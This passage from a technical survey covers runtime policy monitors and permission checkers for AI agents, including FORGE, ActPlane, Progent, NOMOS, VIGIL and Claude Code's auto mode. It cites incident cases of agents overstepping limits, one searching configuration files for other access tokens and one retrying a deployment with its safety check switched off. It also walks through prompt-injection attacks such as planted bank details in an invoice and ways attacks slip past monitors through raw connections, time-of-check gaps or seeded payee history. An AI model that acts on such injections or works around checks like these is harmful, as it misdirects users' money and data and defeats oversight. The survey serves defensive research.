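The third call is the injected payment, and it fails the check no matter how persuasive the planted text was. In the fourth, the agent misreads the amount, and the policy catches the error only if the user notices the extra zero. In the fifth, the agent pays a bill that nobody asked it to pay.

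The policy works because the list comes from a source the attacker cannot write to. *Trident* (2026) applies the same principle to an example in which a caterer's emailed invoice contains a planted notice of new bank details. The payment rule leaves the account number blank, and the monitor fills it in only from a vendor record on file. The email can therefore influence which of three known vendors the agent pays, but it cannot supply an account number. The amount is harder to protect because it appears only in the email, so Trident caps it at $5,000, or at a lower figure if the user's request names one.

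Rule 5 denies calls by default. Without it, somebody would have to foresee every harmful call, including the attempt to add an account. But it also blocks legitimate calls that nobody foresaw, such as the first payment to a new supplier. Agentao is less strict. If a call to a known tool matches no rule, it runs unless the tool's own settings require confirmation.

### When rules conflict

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, uses the same precedence as the invoice policy, so a matching denial overrides any permission. Agentao instead checks the rules set by the host application in order and applies the first that matches. Under that system, the invoice policy would allow the second bill, because rule 2 comes before rule 4. Agentao applies its fixed safety denials and those for the current task before these rules, so that a broad permission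 can't override them.

Order also matters when using a permission exhausts it, because widening a permission can then block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden action. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The list has a permission to delete B followed by one to delete A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either item, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission. It can then delete A again but can no longer delete B.

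Trident reduces such conflicts by layering its policies. An administrator's root policy covers all tasks, a ceiling narrows it for the current task, and a task policy states what the agent may do at the moment. An ordinary call must pass all three. The user can approve an exception to the ceiling or the task policy, but not to the root policy.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Rule 4 requires the monitor to remember earlier calls. Without that memory, the agent could make three payments of 4,000, each within the limit, and spend 12,000 in total. Many monitors do not yet check for such sequences. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit judged each call separately and could not detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

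When Agenra counts calls, an attempt uses up the permission even if the tool then reports an error, since the error may not show whether the action took effect. A payment that timed out may still have gone through, so an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice.

Other rules restrict the order of actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a monitor that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor starts in a state where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to a second state, where the program may do anything except send.

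*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a similar monitor for agents. The monitor's state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. Trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted material removes certain tools. For the banking agent, opening the invoice could remove the tool for emailing outsiders but leave the payment tool, which rule 2 still restricts.

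Such rules are simple to evaluate but block a lot of harmless work. An agent that has read a private calendar could no longer email a public brochure, even though the two are unrelated. To allow that email, the monitor has to track which data may have influenced each message.

### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against declared rules before they run. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor, and the document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. FORGE records the session as a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is an event, with an arrow to any later event that may depend on it.

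| Event | What happens | Labels the rules derive |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | None |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | None |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document | None |
| v3 | The tool returns the document | Tainted |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool again to read an internal file | Tainted |
| v5 | The tool returns the private contents | Tainted, secret |
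| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outsider | Tainted, secret |

The arrows show dependencies. Whatever the model writes depends on everything in the history it has just read, and a tool result depends on the call that produced it. The call at v4 therefore depends on the vendor's document at v3.

When the agent proposes the email, FORGE turns the graph and the call into a list of facts: v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive, v6 sends something outside, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. It then applies rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In a Datalog rule, the statement on the left holds if everything on the right does. One rule labels untrusted input as tainted, and another spreads the label:

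Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′)

This means that an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. The engine applies the rule repeatedly, so the label travels along a chain of any length. A matching pair of rules spreads the "secret" label from sensitive data. The policy itself then needs only one more line:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

All three conditions hold for v6, so FORGE blocks the email and returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else. If the agent had never opened the internal file, the email would have been tainted but not secret, and this rule would not have blocked it. When no rule denies an action, FORGE looks for a rule that allows it. If there is none, FORGE applies the developer's chosen default. Datalog always reaches a single answer from a finite list of facts, so the check cannot run forever.

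An ordered log of events would be enough for one agent that reads everything in sequence, but the graph is more useful when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a private file while another emails a customer, a log may place the read before the email. In the graph, an arrow connects them only if the second agent received something from the first. Without that arrow, the email can be sent.

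FORGE blocks some harmless actions because an arrow means only that one event *may* have influenced another. Once an agent has read both an untrusted page and a private file, this policy blocks all its later emails to outsiders, including those that reveal nothing private. Trident calls this label creep and argues that an agent that replans after every step would soon be unable to continue. Missing arrows are more dangerous than extra ones because the policy cannot check an influence that was not recorded.

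### Checks in the operating system

A tool call does not always show what will happen when it runs. A coding agent can write a script in one call and run it in the next, and the second call contains only the script's name. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program the agent starts, directly or through a script, has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

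Like FORGE, ActPlane spreads labels, but it spreads them between processes (running programs), files and network connections. Suppose a rule protects a file of passwords. A process that reads the file gets a label and passes it to any process it starts and any file it writes. If a labelled process then tries to connect to an outside server, ActPlane can stop it, even if the agent's tool call was only to run a script.

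ActPlane can also enforce order. One example rule forbids a commit, which saves a version of a project's code, unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source files. Running the tests once at the start does not satisfy the rule, because a later edit could have broken something. Zheng and colleagues found that such rules are fairly common. Of the 1,361 policies they collected from the instruction files of 64 software projects, 16 per cent depended on the order of events or the flow of data, while software could check 29 per cent from a single event.

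A rule in ActPlane has one of three effects. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process just after the operation, and "notify" lets the process continue but sends the agent a message. Killing a process keeps a hijacked program from trying another route, but it cannot undo a deletion. The message is useful because an operating system normally returns only an error code, which does not tell the agent how to comply.

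Checks in the kernel also miss some actions. A rule that matches the usual commit program will miss a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still check that program's file writes and network connections. ActPlane also does not inspect file contents. For the banking agent, the tool call is the better place to check because it contains the account and the amount, while the kernel handles only a connection to the bank. *Tether* (2026) tries to bring the two levels closer by translating the system calls it observes into more meaningful actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.

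### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program on its own, without reference to what other runs might have done.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing the program does later can put it right.
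- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. "No payment to an unlisted account" is one, because the monitor can recognise such a payment when the agent proposes it.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the supplier gets paid." However long the bill goes unpaid, the agent could still pay it later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor that stops an agent from paying the wrong account cannot make it pay the right one. Returning an error message instead of halting the program does not let the monitor enforce more rules.

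A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a deadline. "The supplier gets paid by Friday" is a safety property, since an unpaid bill on Saturday is a definite violation, but blocking actions cannot make the payment happen. The monitor can make a required step a condition of another one. No monitor of this kind can guarantee that an agent runs the tests, but ActPlane can block a commit until the agent has run them.

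Schneider's first condition also explains why data-flow rules block harmless actions. An email reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different email, and a monitor cannot determine this from a single run. FORGE and ActPlane therefore enforce a stricter rule against anything the secret *may* have influenced. A stricter rule is not necessarily better, since a monitor that denied every action would satisfy every safety property but make the agent useless.

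Later theorists proved that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold back actions or insert its own. *Kairos* (2026) applies part of this idea by holding an agent's outgoing effects in a staging area while the agent continues, then deciding whether to release them. The delay gives the monitor more evidence, but it works only for actions that can wait. The monitor also has to report any refused effect to the agent, or the agent will continue as if, for example, a blocked payment had gone through.

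### How a harmful action can still run

A monitor cannot stop actions that bypass it. FORGE covers tool calls and the common libraries for web requests, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code which opens a raw network connection would escape it. Schneider had the same concern about the rule against sending after reading, which works only if "send" is defined to include every way of sending a message, even those deep in the system. Kairos puts its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, where everything entering or leaving has to pass. It therefore does not need a list of every tool, as long as the isolation has no gaps.

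Other actions reach the monitor but do something different from what they appear to do. The text of a shell command, for example, may not show which files it will change. A tool can also be built to hide some of what it does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested malicious versions of eight real tools that kept the original descriptions and functions but also performed hidden actions. Its system therefore runs each tool, records what it does and examines its source code, rather than relying on its description. It then applies rules to the results, such as one against network access after a tool has read sensitive data.

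An agent might also misdescribe the arguments it passes, for example by presenting a private report as the public summary. In Agenra, the agent refers to each stored value by a handle. The monitor uses the handle to fetch the value and its recorded origin, so the agent's description has no effect.

#### Changes between the check and the action

An action can be harmless when the monitor checks it and harmful by the time it runs. Suppose the payment call refers to the supplier's record instead of including an account number. The monitor looks up the record, finds an approved account and allows the call. If someone changes the account in the record before the payment tool reads it, the money goes to the new account. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

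Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 agent tasks to test for such flaws. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that depends on it happen together. All three combined reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent. Browser agents have a similar flaw within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies pages that change after the agent has chosen where to click but before the click arrives, so the click does something else. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this flaw is common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

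One remedy is to tie an approval to the exact action. When the user confirms a call, the monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* calculates a digest, a short code derived from the complete call. Changing any argument changes the digest and cancels the confirmation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the software to recheck the conditions when the action runs and to accept each approval only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded.

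A digest can reveal changes to a call, but not to the data the call refers to. If a payment call names only the supplier's record, the account number in that record can change without changing the digest. Wu and colleagues therefore require the software to fill in every detail of the call, including the account number, before the check.

#### Harmful actions that satisfy every rule

Some attacks succeed without breaking any rule. If an attacker changes the amount on the invoice from 1,200 to 4,900, rule 2 still allows the payment. A dishonest supplier already on the list could profit directly. Trident's cap limits the loss but does not prevent it.

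Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their own policies. The agent had to send a public summary of a private report, and a rule required the text to come from a function that selects only the public fields. An attacker could make the agent run that function on a different document. The output passed the check because it still came from the required function, and sending it used up the only message the agent was allowed to send. Adding a rule about the function's input closed the gap, but someone had to recognize the need for it because a monitor enforces only the rules it is given.

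Trident's designers conclude that when a user tells an agent to do whatever Jane's email says, no policy can always distinguish Jane's instructions from an attacker's. In such cases, a defence should at least prevent attacks, even if the agent leaves the task unfinished.

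## Who writes the rules, and what rule-based checks stop and cost

The invoice policy stopped the attacker's payment because somebody had already listed the suppliers' accounts. A company whose agents do many kinds of work needs many such policies. People can write them, or a language model can draft them from the user's request, the company's written procedures or the instructions that come with a tool. These sources differ in whom the company has to trust and in whether the policy is finished before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

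### Policies written by hand

A hand-written policy is normally complete before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads can change it. The company has to trust the author, and most errors come from cases the author did not foresee.

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine, where the agent can't read or edit the policy. The policy states which roles, such as owner or guest, may use each tool, and limits arguments such as file paths and payees. The role rules stop a guest who pretends to be the owner. They don't stop a payment prompted by the planted line in the invoice, because the agent that reads the line is working for its real user and has that user's permissions, so only a limit on the arguments can block the payment.

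Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested broader limits. Before a session starts, someone declares which kinds of action and which resources the task needs. They also list forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. To measure these limits separately from the model's own resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if every injection had worked. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks that send data out fell from 75–100 per cent to zero. Checking actions against the task's declared purpose cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of attacks classed as manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Utility was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other.

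Some of the remaining attacks probably used the same kind of action as the user's task. These limits cannot distinguish the attack's action from the task's, because they do not cover the arguments of a call.

### Policies generated for each task

A fixed policy has to allow whatever any task might need. For example, it must allow sending email so that a user can send Alice an update, even though this is dangerous when the user only wants a summary of unread messages. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) therefore have a language model write a new policy for each task. At first the model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker can't influence it.

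The user's request often doesn't contain enough information to write the full policy. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model has to propose a wider policy based on text that an attacker could have written.

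Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one blocked. If so, the change is an expansion and needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. For example, a change that restricts Slack messages to the user's own account takes effect automatically, but adding a tool that could email a stranger needs approval, even if an injection has caused the model to write that policy.

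In the 2025 AgentDojo results, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. Without updates, the initial policy cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or approve a malicious address. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would face few requests but would still have to judge each one correctly. A vague user request can also make even the initial policy too broad.

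### Policies compiled from written procedures

Many companies already have written rules for their staff. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a language model to turn these into software rules once, before the agent handles any task. Ordinary software then enforces the software rules in a few microseconds per call. The company has to trust whoever wrote the original rules and whoever prepared the list of conditions that the software can test, because the model can only choose conditions from that list.

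The model can introduce errors when it translates procedures into rules. One shop's procedures required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so every conversation would have been stuck at the first step. NOMOS checks for such defects by comparing each draft rule with the tools' descriptions. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate trial with these checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

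A rule can also be enforced correctly but misstate the policy it came from. A telephone company's procedures said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old runs against the rule, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Another faulty rule got through. The airline lets customers upgrade the cabin on basic economy flights but not change the flights, and the compiled rule blocked both.

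They tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. The rules cut the share of the airline agent's database changes that broke the written policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and the shop agent's share from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Many of the violations without the rules were second changes made after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline agent's figure without the rules is 36.8 per cent.

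The agent completed 47.6 per cent of the airline tasks with the rules and 39.2 per cent without them. For the shop, it completed 50.2 per cent with the rules and 52.4 per cent without. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the rules did make the airline agent significantly more consistent when it repeated a task two to four times. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had missed. Because nothing alerts a company to a missing rule, Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules written by hand.

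They also ran Progent and NOMOS on the same AgentDojo banking tasks, again with Gemma as the agent:

| | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

All sixteen attacks that got past Progent occurred in tasks where the user had not named the recipient's account, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. A policy written from that request cannot identify the correct account, so Progent allowed the attacker's. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or who already appeared in the account's history. It blocked the attacker in all these tasks, but in the bill-file task it also blocked the genuine payment, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the file.

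The comparison probably favours NOMOS. AgentDojo has no company procedures to compile, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each environment with the benchmark's attacks in mind, and they revised the banking page after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. Gemma, a much smaller model than the leading ones, wrote Progent's policies. In the 2025 test with GPT-4o, Progent had lowered utility by only about three points, from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

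### Rules fitted to what the agent did

Some agents load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular job. A skill often states limits in plain language, for example that the agent must check an archive before deleting the original files. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these limits into rules using a record of the agent's run. Software first lists the actions, argument names and values that occurred. A language model then translates the written limits using only those terms, and a solver checks the run against the resulting rules. Because the requirements come from the written limits, an agent's bad habit does not become a rule just because it is common.

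This method writes the rules later than the others. By the time the model drafts them, the agent may already have read hostile text, and the drafting model receives samples of text from the run. Software rejects drafts that are malformed or use unknown terms, but a well-formed rule that is too weak would pass. An injection could in principle exploit this. Li and colleagues measured translation mistakes but did not test attacks on the model doing the translation. They suggest saving each skill's compiled rules to avoid the four-second drafting delay, and this would also reduce the exposure to injection. The company also has to trust the skill's written limits, which often come from an outside supplier.

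Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a skill's limits. VIGIL caught 69 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. One false alarm arose because a skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk" when it wrote the rule, so the rule flagged the agent for moving a single event. One missed violation happened inside a script, so it did not appear in the record of tool calls.

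Progent's rules caught 40 of the same violations and wrongly blocked 47 of the harmless runs. Progent needs a list of everything the agent may do, and a skill's instructions rarely contain one. These results come from recorded runs, so they include no attack success rate or utility. Li and colleagues also left out runs where they could not tell whether a limit was broken, and such runs would be harder for any check to judge.

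### Attacks that count as successful and calls that ran

An attack success rate can be a poor guide to what a rule let through. Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS in all four AgentDojo environments with two agent models, and looked at whether a malicious call had really run in each attack that AgentDojo scored as successful:

| Environment and agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NOMOS | Successful and a malicious call ran, NOMOS |
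|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Gemma | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Banking, Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Gemma | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Travel, Gemma | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Travel, Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Office, Gemma | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Office, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The 10.5 per cent for Slack comes from the scoring. AgentDojo scores one of its Slack attacks by the calls the agent proposes, so it counted eleven instances of it as successful even though NOMOS had blocked every malicious call. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with Progent and corrected those results by hand. In the travel environment, most of the remaining successes only required the agent to recommend something in its answer, so there was no call to block.

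Malicious calls ran in three travel cases. In two, one with each model, the agent created a calendar event for the attacker. The written policy forbade this, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and the user's request for an email counted as one. In the third, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for an ordinary message, and the written policy allowed this.

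The last column still understates the harm because it leaves out damage from attacks that AgentDojo scored as failures. In 8 of 288 banking cases with Gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama, the injection led the agent to pay somebody already in the account's history. The attacker received nothing, so the attack success rate stayed at zero, and the rule allowed the payments because the payees were known. The payments totalled $710 with Gemma and $41,250 with Llama. Of the Llama total, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. In nine of the office cases, the Llama agent also deleted the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders, although the rest of the attack failed.

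### What a strict rule costs

The same NOMOS rules affected ordinary work very differently across environments. With Gemma and no attacker, utility fell from 75.0 to 70.0 per cent in travel, 79.2 to 70.8 in banking, 87.5 to 65.0 in the office and 90.5 to 14.3 on Slack. The travel and banking differences could be due to chance, since those environments have only 20 and 16 tasks respectively.

The rules reduce utility most in Slack, because users there ask the agent to act on things it has to find for itself. For example, a user might want a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent can only get the link from the colleague's message. The rule forbids the agent to open a link the user did not name, because an attacker's link would arrive in the same way. An earlier version of the Slack rules mistakenly left several tools unguarded. With that version, malicious calls ran in 15 of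 105 attempted attacks, and utility was 57.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake stopped all 15 and lowered utility to 14.3 per cent.

A strict rule can also make an agent less useful even when few attacks would succeed without it. In July 2026, Kodathala ran AgentDojo banking tasks with Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 20 combinations of task and attack for each model and condition. Without a defence, no attack succeeded against either model. Adding a strict list of permitted payees reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100 to 80 per cent for both models, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

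These samples are small. If one payment accounts for 20 percentage points, the test had only five ordinary tasks. Fable 5 also fell to 80 per cent with a different defence that only marks untrusted text without blocking anything, so losing one task may not mean much. Even zero successes in 20 independent attempts would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14 per cent.

The attack was also a standard one with fixed wording. Chen and colleagues found that recent models that resist such attacks fail far more often once the attacker revises the text. The list did block seven calls that served the attacker's goals. Two attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in runs that used the text-marking defence instead of the list, so the models' own resistance was incomplete.

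Requiring the user to confirm a new payee would avoid many of the task failures, but AgentDojo cannot be used to measure this because its user gives one instruction and never answers a question. Yu and colleagues' first banking policy required a separate confirmation, which they dropped because it made ordinary tasks fail. With a real user, the same rule would cause an interruption instead of a failed task.

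### Checking for a known string

Rules that block a chatbot from repeating its instructions have a nearly perfect record. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, into the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second model played a hostile user and revised its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Five defences, including security warnings in the chatbot's instructions and a screen for hostile messages, each allowed a severe leak within 277 rounds. A filter in ordinary application code, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter may have faced 15,000 attacks alone and another 15,000 combined with the other defences, since Deep and colleagues describe six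 runs of 5,000.

When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combined version, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked small fragments. The filter therefore made a difference, but the test could hardly have detected its failures. The researchers checked for leaks by searching replies for the secrets and for long phrases from the instructions, which is almost the same search the filter performs. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, both searches would have missed it. The result is good evidence that the filter stops the chatbot from revealing secrets word for word.

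The filter's task is easy because the developer knows the exact strings in advance and no honest reply needs to contain them, so the filter can ignore who is asking and why. Payments are harder to check with a rule. Sending 1,200 to a known supplier is right if the user asked for it and wrong if an injection caused it, and the two calls can be identical. The payments to known payees that NOMOS let through were of this kind. Yu and colleagues say that stopping them would take a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested one. Such a rule would need a reliable record of what the user authorised, and users' requests often don't specify this.

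### What a rule guarantees

If every call passes through the monitor, a rule gives the same decision for the same call and the same recorded facts, regardless of what the agent has read or which model runs it. But calls can bypass the monitor. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools enabled alongside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

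The formal guarantees have similar conditions. Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval, but the initial set may already be too large. Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden combination, but only if someone has listed every combination that should be forbidden.

A rule's author also chooses which facts it relies on. NOMOS treats everyone in the account's history as a known payee. An attacker could send the user a small sum to get into that history, and the rule would then allow payments to the attacker. AgentDojo's attackers cannot create such records, so the zero for banking does not cover this case. The software would enforce this weak rule as reliably as a better one. Yu and colleagues recommend that authors qualify such rules, for instance by counting only people the user has paid before or by asking the user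 to confirm.

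## How a model judges whether an action was authorised

Rules work poorly when authorisation depends on what the user meant, as in the request to clean up old branches. A rule applied only to the command to delete remote branches gives the same result whatever the user asked for. A permission checker also reads the user's messages, so it may be able to tell whether the user authorised the deletion.

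Anthropic described such a checker in March 2026, as part of a new "auto mode" for Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them closely. Some users turned the requests off. In auto mode, the checker takes the user's place in deciding what to approve.

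### Which actions reach the checker

Most actions skip the checker. Claude Code runs tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, without review. It also runs actions that the user has permitted in advance, but auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let an agent do almost anything. Edits to files inside the project folder skip review because the user can inspect them later through version control. The checker reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside the project.

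If an agent writes a script inside the project and then runs it, the command that runs it goes to the checker. The checker also receives the agent's earlier tool calls, which include the script's text, and it is instructed to judge what the script would do, however harmless the command looks. It cannot do this for a script that the agent downloaded, because the text never appeared in a tool call. One of the default block rules covers code copied from outside repositories.

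### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The checker's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can edit. The first describes the environment, which is the set of repositories, storage and services that count as internal. By default, it includes only the repository the agent is working in. The second contains more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the environment, disabling security logs and skipping reviews on shared systems. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares.

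For each action, the checker looks for a matching block rule, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user authorised the action. An action that serves the user's goal can still be unauthorised, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If the user asks "can we fix this?", the checker should treat this as a question, not as permission to make changes.

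An action can help with the task and still be unauthorised, as several cases from Anthropic's incident log show. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A token might have solved the problem, but its owner could have issued it for something else. Another agent, after its deployment failed a safety check, tried again with the check switched off. Auto mode should block both actions. It should also block the deletion of the remote branches, which would be irreversible and is based on a vague request.

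### Denials and handoffs between agents

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three consecutive denials, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. When running without a user, Claude Code ends the process instead.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a user's request to the subagent. A hijacked main agent could tell a subagent to delete the remote branches, and a checker given only this instruction would classify the deletion as authorised by the user. Claude Code therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, while the user's messages are still available for comparison.

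It checks again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. This second check covers everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning.

### The two-stage decision

The checker first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reads the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision. Anthropic reserves written reasoning for this second stage because it takes more computing time.

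Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent overstepped while trying to help, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

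The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, and it can release them. Adding it can therefore only reduce false blocks and increase misses. Judging by the figures, it released about 95 per cent of the harmless actions it received and about 11 per cent of the overeager ones.

The drop in false blocks matters because of the limit on denials. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty denials after about 235 reviewed actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

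The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, and for a random sample of that size the 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 30 per cent. The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

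Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to help decide what the checker should read. Reusing them could make the miss rate look lower than it would be on new cases. In later tests, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous requests (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*).

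In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

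### The changes of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In earlier tests, the checker had caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans.

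The August version also has "hard denies", actions that the checker should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The checker no longer has to judge whether the user consented to these actions, but it still has to recognise them.

The checker now also receives some facts about the environment. Before the agent pushes code, the checker gets information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the checker receives the names of files with uncommitted changes. Previously, it judged such commands without information about what they would destroy.

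Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the checker by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the checker, mainly by adding this context. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate across all the attacks had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. The better evidence comes from a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On these, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the original had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against reading 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

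### What the checker should read

Claude Code's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue for its own action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The checker never reads the file, but it can still tell from the user's messages that the user did not ask for this.

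Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs to the checker's input made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. When the checker saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design works poorly when the user leaves the agent to look up the target. In the invoice example, a checker that cannot read the invoice would either let the attack through along with the genuine payment or block both.

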